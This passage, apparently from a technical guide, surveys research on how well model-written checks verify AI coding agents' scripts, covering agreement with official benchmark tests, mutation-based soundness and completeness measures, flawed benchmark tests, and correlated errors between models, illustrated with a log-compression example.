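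The best of these checks create test cases with known answers, as the log tests do. In one task, an agent had to write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals, given only signals from a healthy plate. The directory already contained a placeholder that always answered "the centre". Without the additions, the coding agent wrote a check that ran the program on healthy signals and accepted any point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. Veritas's check altered the signals to simulate damage at three chosen points and required an answer within 3 cm of each. The placeholder failed at the first point.

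Sometimes nobody can construct a known answer to test against. Another task was to find which positions in six protein sequences carry an unnamed feature. Two other coding agents wrote checks that required an exact match with their own guesses, and these checks rejected the only correct attempt. Veritas's check required only a valid format and the right type of amino acid at each position. It judged all seven attempts correctly, but the wrong ones had missing or damaged answer files. A well-formed list of the wrong positions would probably have passed.

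### Measuring agreement

Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts of the generated checks with those of the official checks on four benchmarks, using only cases on which they had first tested the official check. They report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. A plain percentage can mislead when most attempts are wrong. If two runs in ten are right, a check that rejects everything agrees with the truth 80% of the time. Kappa is

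$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c},$$

where $a$ is the share of verdicts that agree and $c$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. If the generated check accepts a share $g$ of the runs and the official check a share $h$, then $c = gh + (1 - g)(1 - h)$. For the check that rejects everything, $a$ and $c$ are both 0.8, so $\kappa = 0$. A check that accepts the two right runs and one wrong one has $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.62$, which gives $\kappa = 0.74$. Perfect agreement gives 1.

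Zhang and colleagues count a missing verdict as wrong, so an agent that delivers no working check loses marks. They ran every coding agent on the same language model, GLM-5.2. Veritas is the open-source coding agent OpenCode with the three additions.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Veritas | OpenCode alone | Best of seven ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench (customer service) | 58 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
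| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 138 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 33 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 39 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but its lead over the best ordinary agent is only 0.03 to 0.08. Two runs of an identical set-up on tau2-bench differed by 0.04 in one case and 0.08 in another, and the table shows a single run of each. Veritas's gain of 0.22 over plain OpenCode on tau2-bench is safely larger than those differences. But Zhang and colleagues developed their additions on the tau2-bench and SWE-bench tasks, so the other two benchmarks are the fairer test.

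They also removed the additions one at a time. On tau2-bench, agreement fell from 0.79 to 0.73 without the evidence header, to 0.47 without the domain rules, and to 0.25 without the authoring principles, well below plain OpenCode's 0.56. Without the principles, the agent had more information but no advice on using it, and it wrote more assertions and rejected more correct runs. The drop without the header is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, but on SWE-bench, removing the header raised the number of missing verdicts from 15 to 46.

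The advantage also depends on the model. With Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Veritas beat the model vendor's own coding agent on all four benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's Codex CLI beat Veritas on the three benchmarks with usable results: 0.72 to 0.69 on SWE-bench, 0.31 to 0.28 on Terminal-Bench and 0.54 to 0.42 on TB-Science. On the fourth, tau2-bench, GPT-5.6 Sol delivered almost no checks for the banking tasks with either agent. Instructions that help one model write tests may hinder a stronger one, so an operator should test them on the model in use.

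The generated checks mostly err by rejecting correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checks rejected 97% of the attempts that did nothing and 89% of those with incomplete or damaged results, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Few of these errors come from missing verdicts, since only 7 of 189 attempts lacked one. If an agent's script fails a model-generated test, the test may well be wrong, so the agent should compare the failed assertion with the request before changing the script.

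### Checks on states that agents produced

Zhang and colleagues constructed most of their attempts, for example by damaging a reference solution. Real agents' mistakes can be harder to detect. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) compared generated checks with an independent check on states that agents produced while doing the task.

The system starts from the instruction and the initial state. A model describes several possible end states, some correct, some plainly wrong and some almost correct. A program builds each one in an isolated copy of the environment. A model then writes a check and revises it until the check classifies those states well enough.

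For 30 tasks that involve reorganising or analysing files, the system built 141 such states, and its checks agreed with the benchmark's official check on every one. On 122 different states that agents had produced, the checks agreed with it on 113, with three false passes and six false alarms. Perfect agreement on the system's own states therefore overstated how good the checks were, which isn't surprising, since Claude had produced both the states and the checks. The 122 states aren't a random sample, because Li and colleagues kept only the state that each generated check had ranked highest in its round.

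One false pass came from a task in which the agent had to copy a directory structure and put a placeholder file in every empty folder. The generated check looked in only five of the eight empty folders, so it passed a result in which the other three had no placeholders. The system had built a state with missing placeholders, but that state was missing all of them, so checking five folders was enough to catch it. For the logs, a state missing one compressed copy is a better test than a state missing all of them.

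Once Li and colleagues knew of a false pass, the system could repair the check. It compared the faulty state with a good one from a stronger agent, built new test states from the differences, and added the three missing paths to the check. This worked for all three false passes, but finding them required the official check, which a user with a new request doesn't have. Li and colleagues considered flagging every accepted state that differs from the stronger agent's. This would have caught all three false passes but also flagged 10 of the 18 correct states, because many tasks have more than one right result.

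The checks were good enough to guide an agent's work. Li and colleagues used them to score repeated attempts by an agent running GLM-5.2, while another model revised the agent's instructions between rounds. The number of tasks that passed the official check rose from 6 to 18 of 30. Some of that gain may come from trying more often, since they did not compare the result with the same number of unguided attempts.

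The system couldn't build a useful check for some tasks. Li and colleagues set aside three of 21 database tasks because the database snapshot didn't show whether the task had succeeded. Similarly, if the user also asks for the compressed logs to be readable only by administrators, a check that reads file contents can't verify that requirement. The check's author then has to add file permissions to the evidence or list the requirement as not checked.

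## Finding out whether the check itself is right

Even without an official check to compare against, the agent can try its own check on results that it already knows to be right or wrong, in a disposable copy of the system, before the check has to judge a real run. The trial has four steps:

1. Run the check on the untouched initial state. It must fail.
2. Run it on results known to be right. It must pass on all of them.
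3. Spoil a right result in one place at a time and run the check on each version. It must fail every time.
4. Do all of this again. The verdicts must stay the same.

### The four steps on the log check

There are two candidate checks for the log request so far. The one-line check only looks for `.log` files older than 30 days, while the Python program also compares contents. Suppose the test directory holds the eight logs, named `a.log` (2 days old) to `h.log` (400 days old).

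For the first step, the agent runs script A, which does nothing. Both checks reject the result, because five old logs are still there.

For the second step, the agent runs script C, and both checks accept it. The agent should also try a correct script that works differently, such as one that compresses harder with `gzip -9`, which both checks also accept. A check that compared the `.gz` files byte for byte with those from script C would wrongly reject this script, because the harder setting produces different bytes that unpack to the same log.

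After two steps, the weak check looks as good as the full one. The third step separates them. The Python program runs a script itself, so the agent can produce a spoiled result by adding one command to script C:

```
cd /srv/app/logs
find . -type f -name '*.log' -mmin +43200 -exec gzip {} +   # right so far
: > h.log.gz                                                # empty one copy
```

The table lists ten such alterations. Each changes only one or two files, because a result that is wrong everywhere is too easy to catch. The first column of verdicts comes from the weak check. Each later column adds one clause to the check, and the last column shows the verdicts of the full program.

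| Alteration | No old `.log` remains | + each has a `.gz` file | + it unpacks to the original | + all else unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a copy (`rm h.log.gz`) | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Empty a copy (`: > h.log.gz`) | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Cut the end off a copy (`truncate -s -10 h.log.gz`) | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Swap the contents of two copies | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
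| Bring back an original (`gunzip -k h.log.gz`) | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Compress the 29.5-day-old log (`gzip c.log`) | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Delete a recent log (`rm a.log`) | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Add a line to a recent log (`echo x >> a.log`) | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Let anyone overwrite a copy (`chmod 666 h.log.gz`) | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
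| Delete a file outside the directory (`rm ../app.conf`) | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| **Flawed results accepted, of 10** | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The weak check lets through nine of the ten flawed results. The full program lets through two, because it doesn't check permissions or anything outside the log directory.

The fourth step also catches the weak check, which accepts a correct run in the evening but rejects the same directory the next morning, because the 29.5-day-old log is by then more than 30 days old. The full program doesn't have this fault, since it makes its list of old logs before the run. It does raise the false alarm mentioned earlier, when the application writes to a recent log during the run. An idle test container will never trigger that false alarm, so at least one repetition should have the application running.

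### Rejecting for the wrong reason

When the agent cuts the end off a copy, `gzip.decompress` raises an error before the program reaches its assertion. This still counts as a rejection, but the agent should record the cause. A check that always crashes because of its own bug also rejects every spoiled result, so it can appear to work.

Sion and April's test runner called every test without arguments, so tests designed to take several sets of inputs crashed on every service, including the correct reference. These made up 282 of the 323 tests they had counted as invalid. In the set-up that detected the most planted faults, a release gate that treated every crash as a failure blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. They discovered the error when the coding agent refused to act on the reported failures and pointed out that the tests had received no arguments. Sion and April conclude that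 a test runner should reject a test it can't execute instead of reporting it as failed.

Running every test on the reference first, and dropping those that fail, would have cut the false blocks from 14 to 2. The other two came from tests that required something the specification leaves open but the reference happens to satisfy. When Sion and April fixed the fault without dropping any tests, the gate still blocked correct programs in 8 of the 15 runs, although only 0.7% of the tests were wrong. One wrong test is enough to block a program. If each of 100 tests independently has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is $1 - 0.993^{100}$, or about half.

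### Targets that are already true

*Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter form of the first step. A pipeline generates tasks, simulated environments and checks for training a language model to use tools. Each check consists of several small conditions that must all hold. For a task that changes the environment, the pipeline first tests the target conditions on the initial state. It regenerates or revises any that are already true, so that the model must change something to succeed.

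Testing each target separately before the run catches more than running the whole check once. The whole check fails if any clause fails, which can hide another clause that is always true, such as "every `.gz` file comes from an old log". Only targets have to be false at the start. A frame condition, such as "the recent logs are unchanged", has to be true then, or it will raise false alarms. Whoever writes a check can therefore sort its clauses into those that must be false before the run and those that must be true, and look again at any that behave otherwise.

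An agent can't rewrite a user's request the way Yuan and colleagues could rewrite their tasks. If a user asks it to uninstall a program that isn't installed, the target is already true, so the agent should say there is nothing to do and leave the check unchanged.

### Soundness and completeness

These trials measure what Lahiri calls soundness and completeness. A specification is sound if it doesn't reject correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. An unsound specification causes false alarms, and an incomplete one causes false passes. The terms can mislead readers who know program verifiers, because a sound verifier is one that never approves a wrong program, which is closer to what Lahiri calls complete.

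Both properties can be measured with tests alone, before any code exists. Let $T$ be a set of tests, each with an input $i$ and its right output $o$, and write $S(i, o)$ when the specification accepts that output. The specification is sound with respect to $T$ if

$$\forall (i, o) \in T:\ S(i, o).$$

Now let $M(o)$ be a set of altered versions of $o$. Completeness is the share of them that the specification rejects:

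$$\frac{\sum_{(i,o) \in T} |\{o' \in M(o) : \neg S(i, o')\}|}{\sum_{(i,o) \in T} |M(o)|}.$$

If we treat the end state of the log directory as the output, the weak check and the full program are both sound on the two correct results above. The weak check has a completeness of 1/10, and the full program has a completeness of 8/10. Researchers measured GPT-4's postconditions for Python functions, discussed earlier, in much the same two ways, except that they altered programs instead of outputs.

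Lahiri's common-elements example, from the first section, shows how the score exposes a weak specification. The core of the specification, in Dafny, was

```
x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

for every `x`, and a second line forbade duplicates. The arrow means "only if", so an empty result satisfies the statement whatever the lists contain. The correction replaces it with `<==>`, "if and only if". For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right answer is [2, 3], and the two versions judge some altered answers as follows.

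| Altered result | With `==>` | With `<==>` |
|---|---|---|
| [] | accepts | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [1, 2, 3] | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | rejects | rejects |
| [3, 2] | accepts | accepts |

The one-way version scores 2/5 and the corrected one 4/5. The measure is a fraction because a perfect score isn't always the goal. In the last row, [3, 2] is wrong only if the user cares about the order, and the check should pass an alteration that leaves the result acceptable.

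Lahiri's earlier study, *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), compared such scores with the labels expert reviewers had given model-written specifications. Each example had three tests, with up to five altered outputs per test. With a few exceptions, specifications the experts called strong scored above 0.66 and those they called weak scored below. One weak specification, for a function that counts certain substrings, required only that the count not be negative. The scores also revealed three wrong labels and two specifications that contradicted themselves because of copying errors, all of which the reviewers had missed.

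The score's reliability depends on the alterations. Lahiri notes that they should resemble the mistakes that people and models really make, and flipping a true to a false may not. One way to get more natural mistakes is to alter the program and let it produce the wrong results. *MutDafny* (2025) does this for Dafny by introducing small faults into a program and looking for ones that the specification fails to expose. Its rules for creating faults are drawn from 147 that researchers had proposed for six other languages.

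For the logs, the agent could change `+43200` in script C to `-43200`, which compresses the recent logs and leaves the old ones. The agent could also change `+43200` to `+43300`. The full check accepts this second mutant because none of the eight logs has an age between the two limits. Adding a log that is 30 days and one hour old to the test directory would let the check catch it.

### Testing a specification that a model wrote

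A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is strong enough. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Faria, Trigo and colleagues gave models 110 small Dafny programs, each with an English description and some tests, and asked for the formal specification and everything else the verifier needs for a proof. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together succeeded on 98.2% of the programs within eight attempts.

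The tests checked the specification rather than the code. When Dafny verifies code that calls a function, it uses only the function's precondition and postcondition and ignores its body. A test that calls the function and asserts the right answer therefore passes only if the postcondition implies that answer.

A function in one program searches a list for a value and returns its position, or -1 if the value is absent. One of Claude Opus 4.5's postconditions required the value to be absent if the result is -1, and to be at the returned position if the result is zero or more. This allows results below -1, such as -7. The code never returns such results, so the verifier approved it, but every test failed until the model also ruled them out.

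Faria and colleagues examined 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, excluding syntax errors and time-outs, and found only seven (about 4%) with a weak postcondition. But in those seven, the verifier had approved the function itself, so only the tests prevented the weak postcondition from being accepted.

Another attempt at the same function had the opposite problem, a specification that was too strict. The description asked for any position that holds the value, but the postcondition required the first one. The code scans from the beginning and always finds the first, so both the proof and the ordinary tests succeeded. But a correct program that scans from the end would not meet the specification. To catch this, Faria and colleagues added statements that the verifier should be unable to prove, such as "the position of 3 in [3, 2, 1, 3] is 0". If the verifier does prove such a statement,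 the specification is too strict.

In the researchers' own comparison, 106 of the 110 final specifications were equivalent to expert-written ones. Of the other four, one was too strict in this way and three left out a precondition. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four after the extra statements exposed the errors. These were textbook algorithms with tests the researchers had carefully refined, so an agent that has to write its own tests will probably catch fewer errors.

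### Five gates for an official check

Zhang and colleagues needed trustworthy verdicts to score Veritas's generated checks against, so they first tested the official checks that came with the benchmarks. For each task, they built candidate results whose correctness they knew or could establish. A near-miss is a correct solution with one step removed or one value slightly changed, and the check must reject it. An equivalent is a correct solution with something harmless added, such as an extra read-only query, and the check must accept it. Each task then had to pass up to five gates.

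| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| G1 | The check accepts the reference solution. |
| G2 | It accepts some candidates and rejects others. |
| G3 | If someone deletes one clause of the check, at least one candidate exposes the deletion. |
| G4 | A person settles every case in which the verdict contradicts the expected one. |
| G5 | Three runs give the same verdicts. |

G3 tests the candidates as well as the check. In the full log program, deleting the assertion that each original is gone changes no verdict in the table of ten, because the last assertion also fails if a log is left over. Deleting the assertion that each copy exists changes no verdict either, because the program then stops with an error when it tries to read the missing file. Both assertions are redundant, though they give clearer error messages. Deleting either of the other two lets flawed results pass. When a deletion changes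 no verdict, either the deleted clause is unnecessary or the candidates are missing a case, and someone has to work out which.

G4 matters because an altered result may still be right. Zhang and colleagues derived 133 candidates from Terminal-Bench tasks by cutting the reference script short or damaging its output files. The official tests accepted 44 of them, but inspection showed that 34 of those still met every requirement of the task, so only 10 were false passes. The tests rejected 67% of all candidates, but if all 89 rejections were correct, they caught 89 of the 99 wrong results, or 90%.

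They ran all five gates on tau2-bench and SWE-bench Verified, but only G1, G2 and G4 on Terminal-Bench and TB-Science. In tau2-bench, the check judged every candidate correctly on 89 of 146 airline and banking tasks. On 33 others, it accepted at least one near-miss, and on average it caught only about half of the near-misses. On the remaining 24, the right outcome was to leave the database alone, so an agent that did nothing also passed the database comparison, and 23 of these tasks had no other check. For tasks like these, a check of the final state alone can't satisfy the must-fail-at-start rule, so the check needs other evidence, such as what the agent told the customer.

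### Checks that experts wrote

Zhang and colleagues also audited other benchmarks and found mostly false passes. In Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, 27 of 82 checks accepted a wrong result or rejected a right one. One of them compared five totals to judge a program that loads customer transactions into a database, and it gave full marks even when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks with hand-written checks, 36 of 106 checks still gave full marks after one block of changes was removed from the correct solution. MCP-Atlas uses a language model as its judge, and on 72 of 500 tasks the judge gave different verdicts when run twice on the same input.

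They counted only defects that they could demonstrate by running a candidate. This was sensible, because a language model that read the source code of the Agents' Last Exam checks reported 723 suspected defects, and a second model, asked to refute them, rejected all but 158. Reading a check is a good way to find alterations to try, but the check has to be run on them to confirm a defect.

The tests in SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, mostly err the other way, by rejecting correct solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that SWE-bench gives an agent a code repository and the description of a real issue, and asks for a change that fixes it. The tests come from the change that the project's developers eventually accepted. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, these developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks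 for tests that could reject valid solutions, and the screening discarded 68.3% of the tasks. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the rest. A year later, other researchers found that 26 of the 500 had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, reports a further audit. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required implementation details that the description never mentioned. One test for the Python tool pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a solution that names the function differently fails before any test runs. Other tests were too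 wide. For example, the description of one task from the mathematics library SymPy covers one issue, but the tests cover three.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where one would expect to find broken tests. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. But those 82 had already passed the screening by 93 developers.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, as the replacement. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, these tasks come from real projects and are too strict, too vague or misleading for a model. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, which reports one person's separate audit of the whole set,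 puts the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15 to 24%. Some of those tasks have tests that require the exact class names the original developers used.

All these tests pass on the reference solution, so the second step would have approved them if it used only that one correct result. A second correct solution, written by someone who had seen only the description, would have exposed the narrow tests. For a one-off script, the agent can write this second solution in one extra attempt in a fresh session.

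### Whether people can judge a specification

None of these trials can show that the known good result is what the user wanted. Only the user can confirm that, and the user may not be able to understand the specification. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people interpret specifications written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing such as "whenever the alarm sounds, the valve closes within ten seconds". Participants, some of them experts in formal methods and others with no training in them, had to judge whether a system that obeyed such specifications would behave safely and reach its goal. The researchers concluded that the specifications are not naturally easy to interpret, and that the experts were overconfident about how easy they are.

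Timing rules may be harder to read than a statement about files, so the result doesn't transfer directly to postconditions. But the expert reviewers who called the common-elements specification strong were reading only two short lines of Dafny. Writing specifications is no easier. In a small trial by Faria and colleagues, seven master's students with six weeks of Dafny experience had 15 minutes per task to write the annotations for simple algorithms. They succeeded on 42% of the tasks by hand and on 86% with a tool that let a language model draft the annotations. The programs came with tests that would fail if the specification was wrong, but a user approving a log check has no such tests.

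One remedy is to translate the specification back into plain language and let the user compare it with the request. The model that translates should see only the specification, because if it has also seen the request, it may describe what the specification was meant to require. An accurate translation of the weak log check would be "After the run, the directory contains no `.log` file last modified more than 30 days ago." A user reading this has a fair chance of noticing that it doesn't mention compressed copies.

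Missing clauses are harder to notice in a longer text. "Every element of the result occurs in both lists, and none occurs twice" is a faithful translation of the faulty Dafny specification, and many readers would approve it. A concrete case is easier to judge, as in TiCoder, so the agent should show the user the altered results that the check still accepts:

```
The check would also accept a run that:
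  - lets any user on the server overwrite a compressed log
  - deletes a file outside /srv/app/logs
Is either of these a problem?
```

A second model can also test the plain-language translation of a check by writing a new check from that text alone. If the two checks disagree on any of the altered results, the translation has lost or added something. Lahiri similarly recommends comparing code, comments and formal annotations with one another. But Lahiri describes plain-language explanations of formal properties as largely unexplored, so it is unclear how much these translations improve users' judgment.

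### The Verification Contract

Sion and April propose that a person inspect a Verification Contract instead of the code. A specification states what the system must do, and the contract adds what someone must demonstrate before the person accepts the system. For each requirement, the contract lists claims that a test could refute and the evidence needed to support them, including thresholds. In their example of a document service, one claim is that no user's request ever returns another user's document. The evidence includes altering the service's authorisation code and confirming that the tests detect every alteration. The contract also lists open questions, such as whether an administrator may read every document, so that nobody settles them without saying so.

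An agent may draft the contract, but a person has to approve it before anyone writes the program, so that whoever builds the program can't adjust the claims to fit. Its length depends on the number of requirements and risks, not on the amount of code. For the log request, it could be this short:

```
Request   compress the logs older than 30 days, remove the originals
Claims    1  every old log survives as a .gz file with the same contents
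          2  no old log remains under its old name
          3  nothing else in the directory changes
Evidence  the check fails on the untouched directory
          it passes after two different correct scripts
          it rejects the eight altered results that break claims 1 to 3
          three runs give the same verdicts
Open      may the permissions of the compressed copies change?
Not       files outside the directory
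checked
```

Sion and April haven't tested whether contracts help. The verifiers in their experiment worked directly from the specification. The closest evidence is about open questions, which verifiers raised in 91% of runs when they wrote tests before seeing the code. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in the document service. The Claude verifiers raised two of them, the treatment of capital letters outside the English alphabet and the validity of an empty payment key, in three to five runs out of five. No verifier raised the question about the administrator that appears in the researchers' own sample contract. A user who approves a contract should therefore look for missing questions as well as answer the ones it lists.

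## When the same model writes the script and the check

A check that a model writes for its own script is weaker evidence than an independent check. The script and the check may agree because both are right or because both contain the same mistake, and a user who sees only the pass can't tell which. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when redundant parts fail together from one cause. This can happen in two ways when an agent checks its own work, and a third weakness remains even when the script is correct.

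The script and the check can contain the same misreading of the request, as in Lahiri's example of removing duplicates from a list. If nobody had asked the user what "older" means, the model might have used the date in the file name for both. The two would then always agree, and both would be wrong about a log with an old date in its name that the application wrote to yesterday.

The check can also copy a fault from the script. Here the model understands the request but writes the script with the faulty `-mtime +30`, then reuses the condition when it lists the old logs for the check:

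```
# the script
find /srv/app/logs -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -exec gzip {} +

# the check, before the run: which logs are old?
find /srv/app/logs -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30 > /tmp/old.txt
```

Both lines miss the 30.5-day-old log, so the check passes with four compressed logs instead of five. It would also reject the correct script C, because it requires the 30.5-day-old log to stay unchanged.

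Finally, the script can be right while the check tests only what its author thought of. A check might verify the five compressed copies but not the recent logs. That does no harm tonight, but if someone later mistypes the limit of 43,200 minutes as 4,320, the script will compress every log older than three days and the check will still pass.

These weaknesses need different remedies. Writing the check in a fresh session that hasn't seen the script prevents copying, but that session works from the same ambiguous sentence and may misread it in the same way.

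### Programs that fail together

N-version programming, which is older than language models, relies on the hope that separate authors make different mistakes. Several teams write the same program from one specification, the system runs all the versions, and a vote decides the output. The method is as reliable as promised only if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students had 15 worked examples for debugging, and a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random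 inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a reference program.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If program $i$ fails on a share $p_i$ of the inputs and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - p_j).$$

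With the failure counts in the paper, this predicts about 127 such inputs in a million. The experiment produced 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations higher, so chance can't explain the difference. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, but forgot to test for 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blame neither fault on the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. Programmers at both universities made the shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

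Some engineers proposed testing critical software by writing two versions and accepting any output that both produced. A model does much the same when it works out the right answer itself and compares the script's result with it.

Knight and Leveson studied one application, with programs of at most about a thousand lines, and concluded that redundancy may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but not that it is useless. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) added that minor differences in the development environment would probably do little to reduce the shared faults.

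In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On the million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

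Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected solutions to 224 contest problems from twelve models, using five programming languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. For each pair of remaining programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail 5 of 20 tests, chance predicts $5 \times 5 / 20 = 1.25$ shared failures. On average, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 71.8%.

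In the same study, majority votes among three programs achieved 43% overall of the gain that independence would allow. The figure was 27% when all three programs came from the same model and 44% when they came from a mixture of models. Varying the prompt made almost no difference (41% against 44%).

Programs that fail on different inputs may still share a cause. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs by hand. On one problem, 34 of them failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of looking at totals for a grid and ignoring how its values were arranged.

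### Errors that models have in common

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest way to see how much models' errors overlap, because two models that are both wrong can still choose different wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on a leaderboard of 71 were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and size.

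Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key. The judging model overrated weaker models because it marked wrong answers as right when they matched its own. It underrated stronger models because it marked them down on questions it got wrong itself. A check that relies on a model's own idea of the right answer can produce false passes and false alarms in the same way.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 science questions. In one of them, all four calculated an amount of energy correctly but gave it per mole, the usual convention in chemistry, when the question's author wanted it per gram. A request to delete "files over 10 MB" can lead to the same kind of mistake, since a megabyte can mean 1,000,000 or 1,048,576 bytes.

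Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten model judges choose the better of two responses on over a thousand items with known answers. The average correlation $\bar\rho$ between the judges' errors was 0.206. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5.$$

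All ten judges ran on small open models. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were much more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Suppose two such judges are each wrong on 8% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of items. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5%, which is roughly six in ten of the first judge's mistakes. The second judge would therefore catch only about four in ten of those mistakes, despite being right on 92% of items overall. These judges compared written responses, so the rate for scripts may differ, but the effect should appear wherever the same cases are hard for both models.

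Findings differ on whether stronger models share more errors. Kim and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues found that they do, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The choice of models may explain the difference. In the Nogueira study, which looked at code, the weaker models shared crude faults that the strongest ones avoided, such as programs too slow for large inputs. The study also had no group of equally strong frontier models to compare with one another.

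Company names are a poor guide to which models differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much space they saved by compressing each pair of models' answers together. Pairs with smaller savings, which indicate less shared structure, also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The shared errors, corrected for chance, fell from 0.167 in the most similar fifth of pairs to 0.086 in the least similar fifth. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict shared errors. The association with compression is weak (a rank correlation of -0.22 after controlling for meaning and ability), so the measure can suggest which models to pair but can't replace testing the pair.

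### Tests that follow faulty code

Models make some of the same errors even when they never see each other's work. An agent that writes a script and then a check in one conversation can also see the script while it writes the check. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the harm this does.

The study used two small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini), Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tasks came from three benchmarks of Python problems: HumanEval+ (164 tasks), MBPP (974) and BigCodeBench (1,140). Each task had a correct reference program and tests. Every model wrote ten solutions per task.

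From these they kept only programs that ran but gave a wrong output on at least one reference test. They dropped programs that failed more than half of the reference tests, because those were too easy to catch. If several remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests. This left a set of subtle faults that models had actually made.

Each model then wrote tests for the faulty programs. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference. In the set-up that imitates ordinary use, the model's faulty program appeared earlier in the conversation as its own answer, followed by a request for tests. Those tests detected about 14% of the faults. Tests that the model wrote in a fresh session from the task description alone detected 25%.

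A separate comparison used only fresh sessions, but some were given the faulty program along with the description. The table shows how many percentage points lower detection was in those sessions than in sessions given only the description.

| Model | Program earlier in the same conversation | Program pasted into a fresh session |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13.8 | 15.2 |
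| GPT-4.1 mini | 17.7 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.6 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9 | 10.7 |

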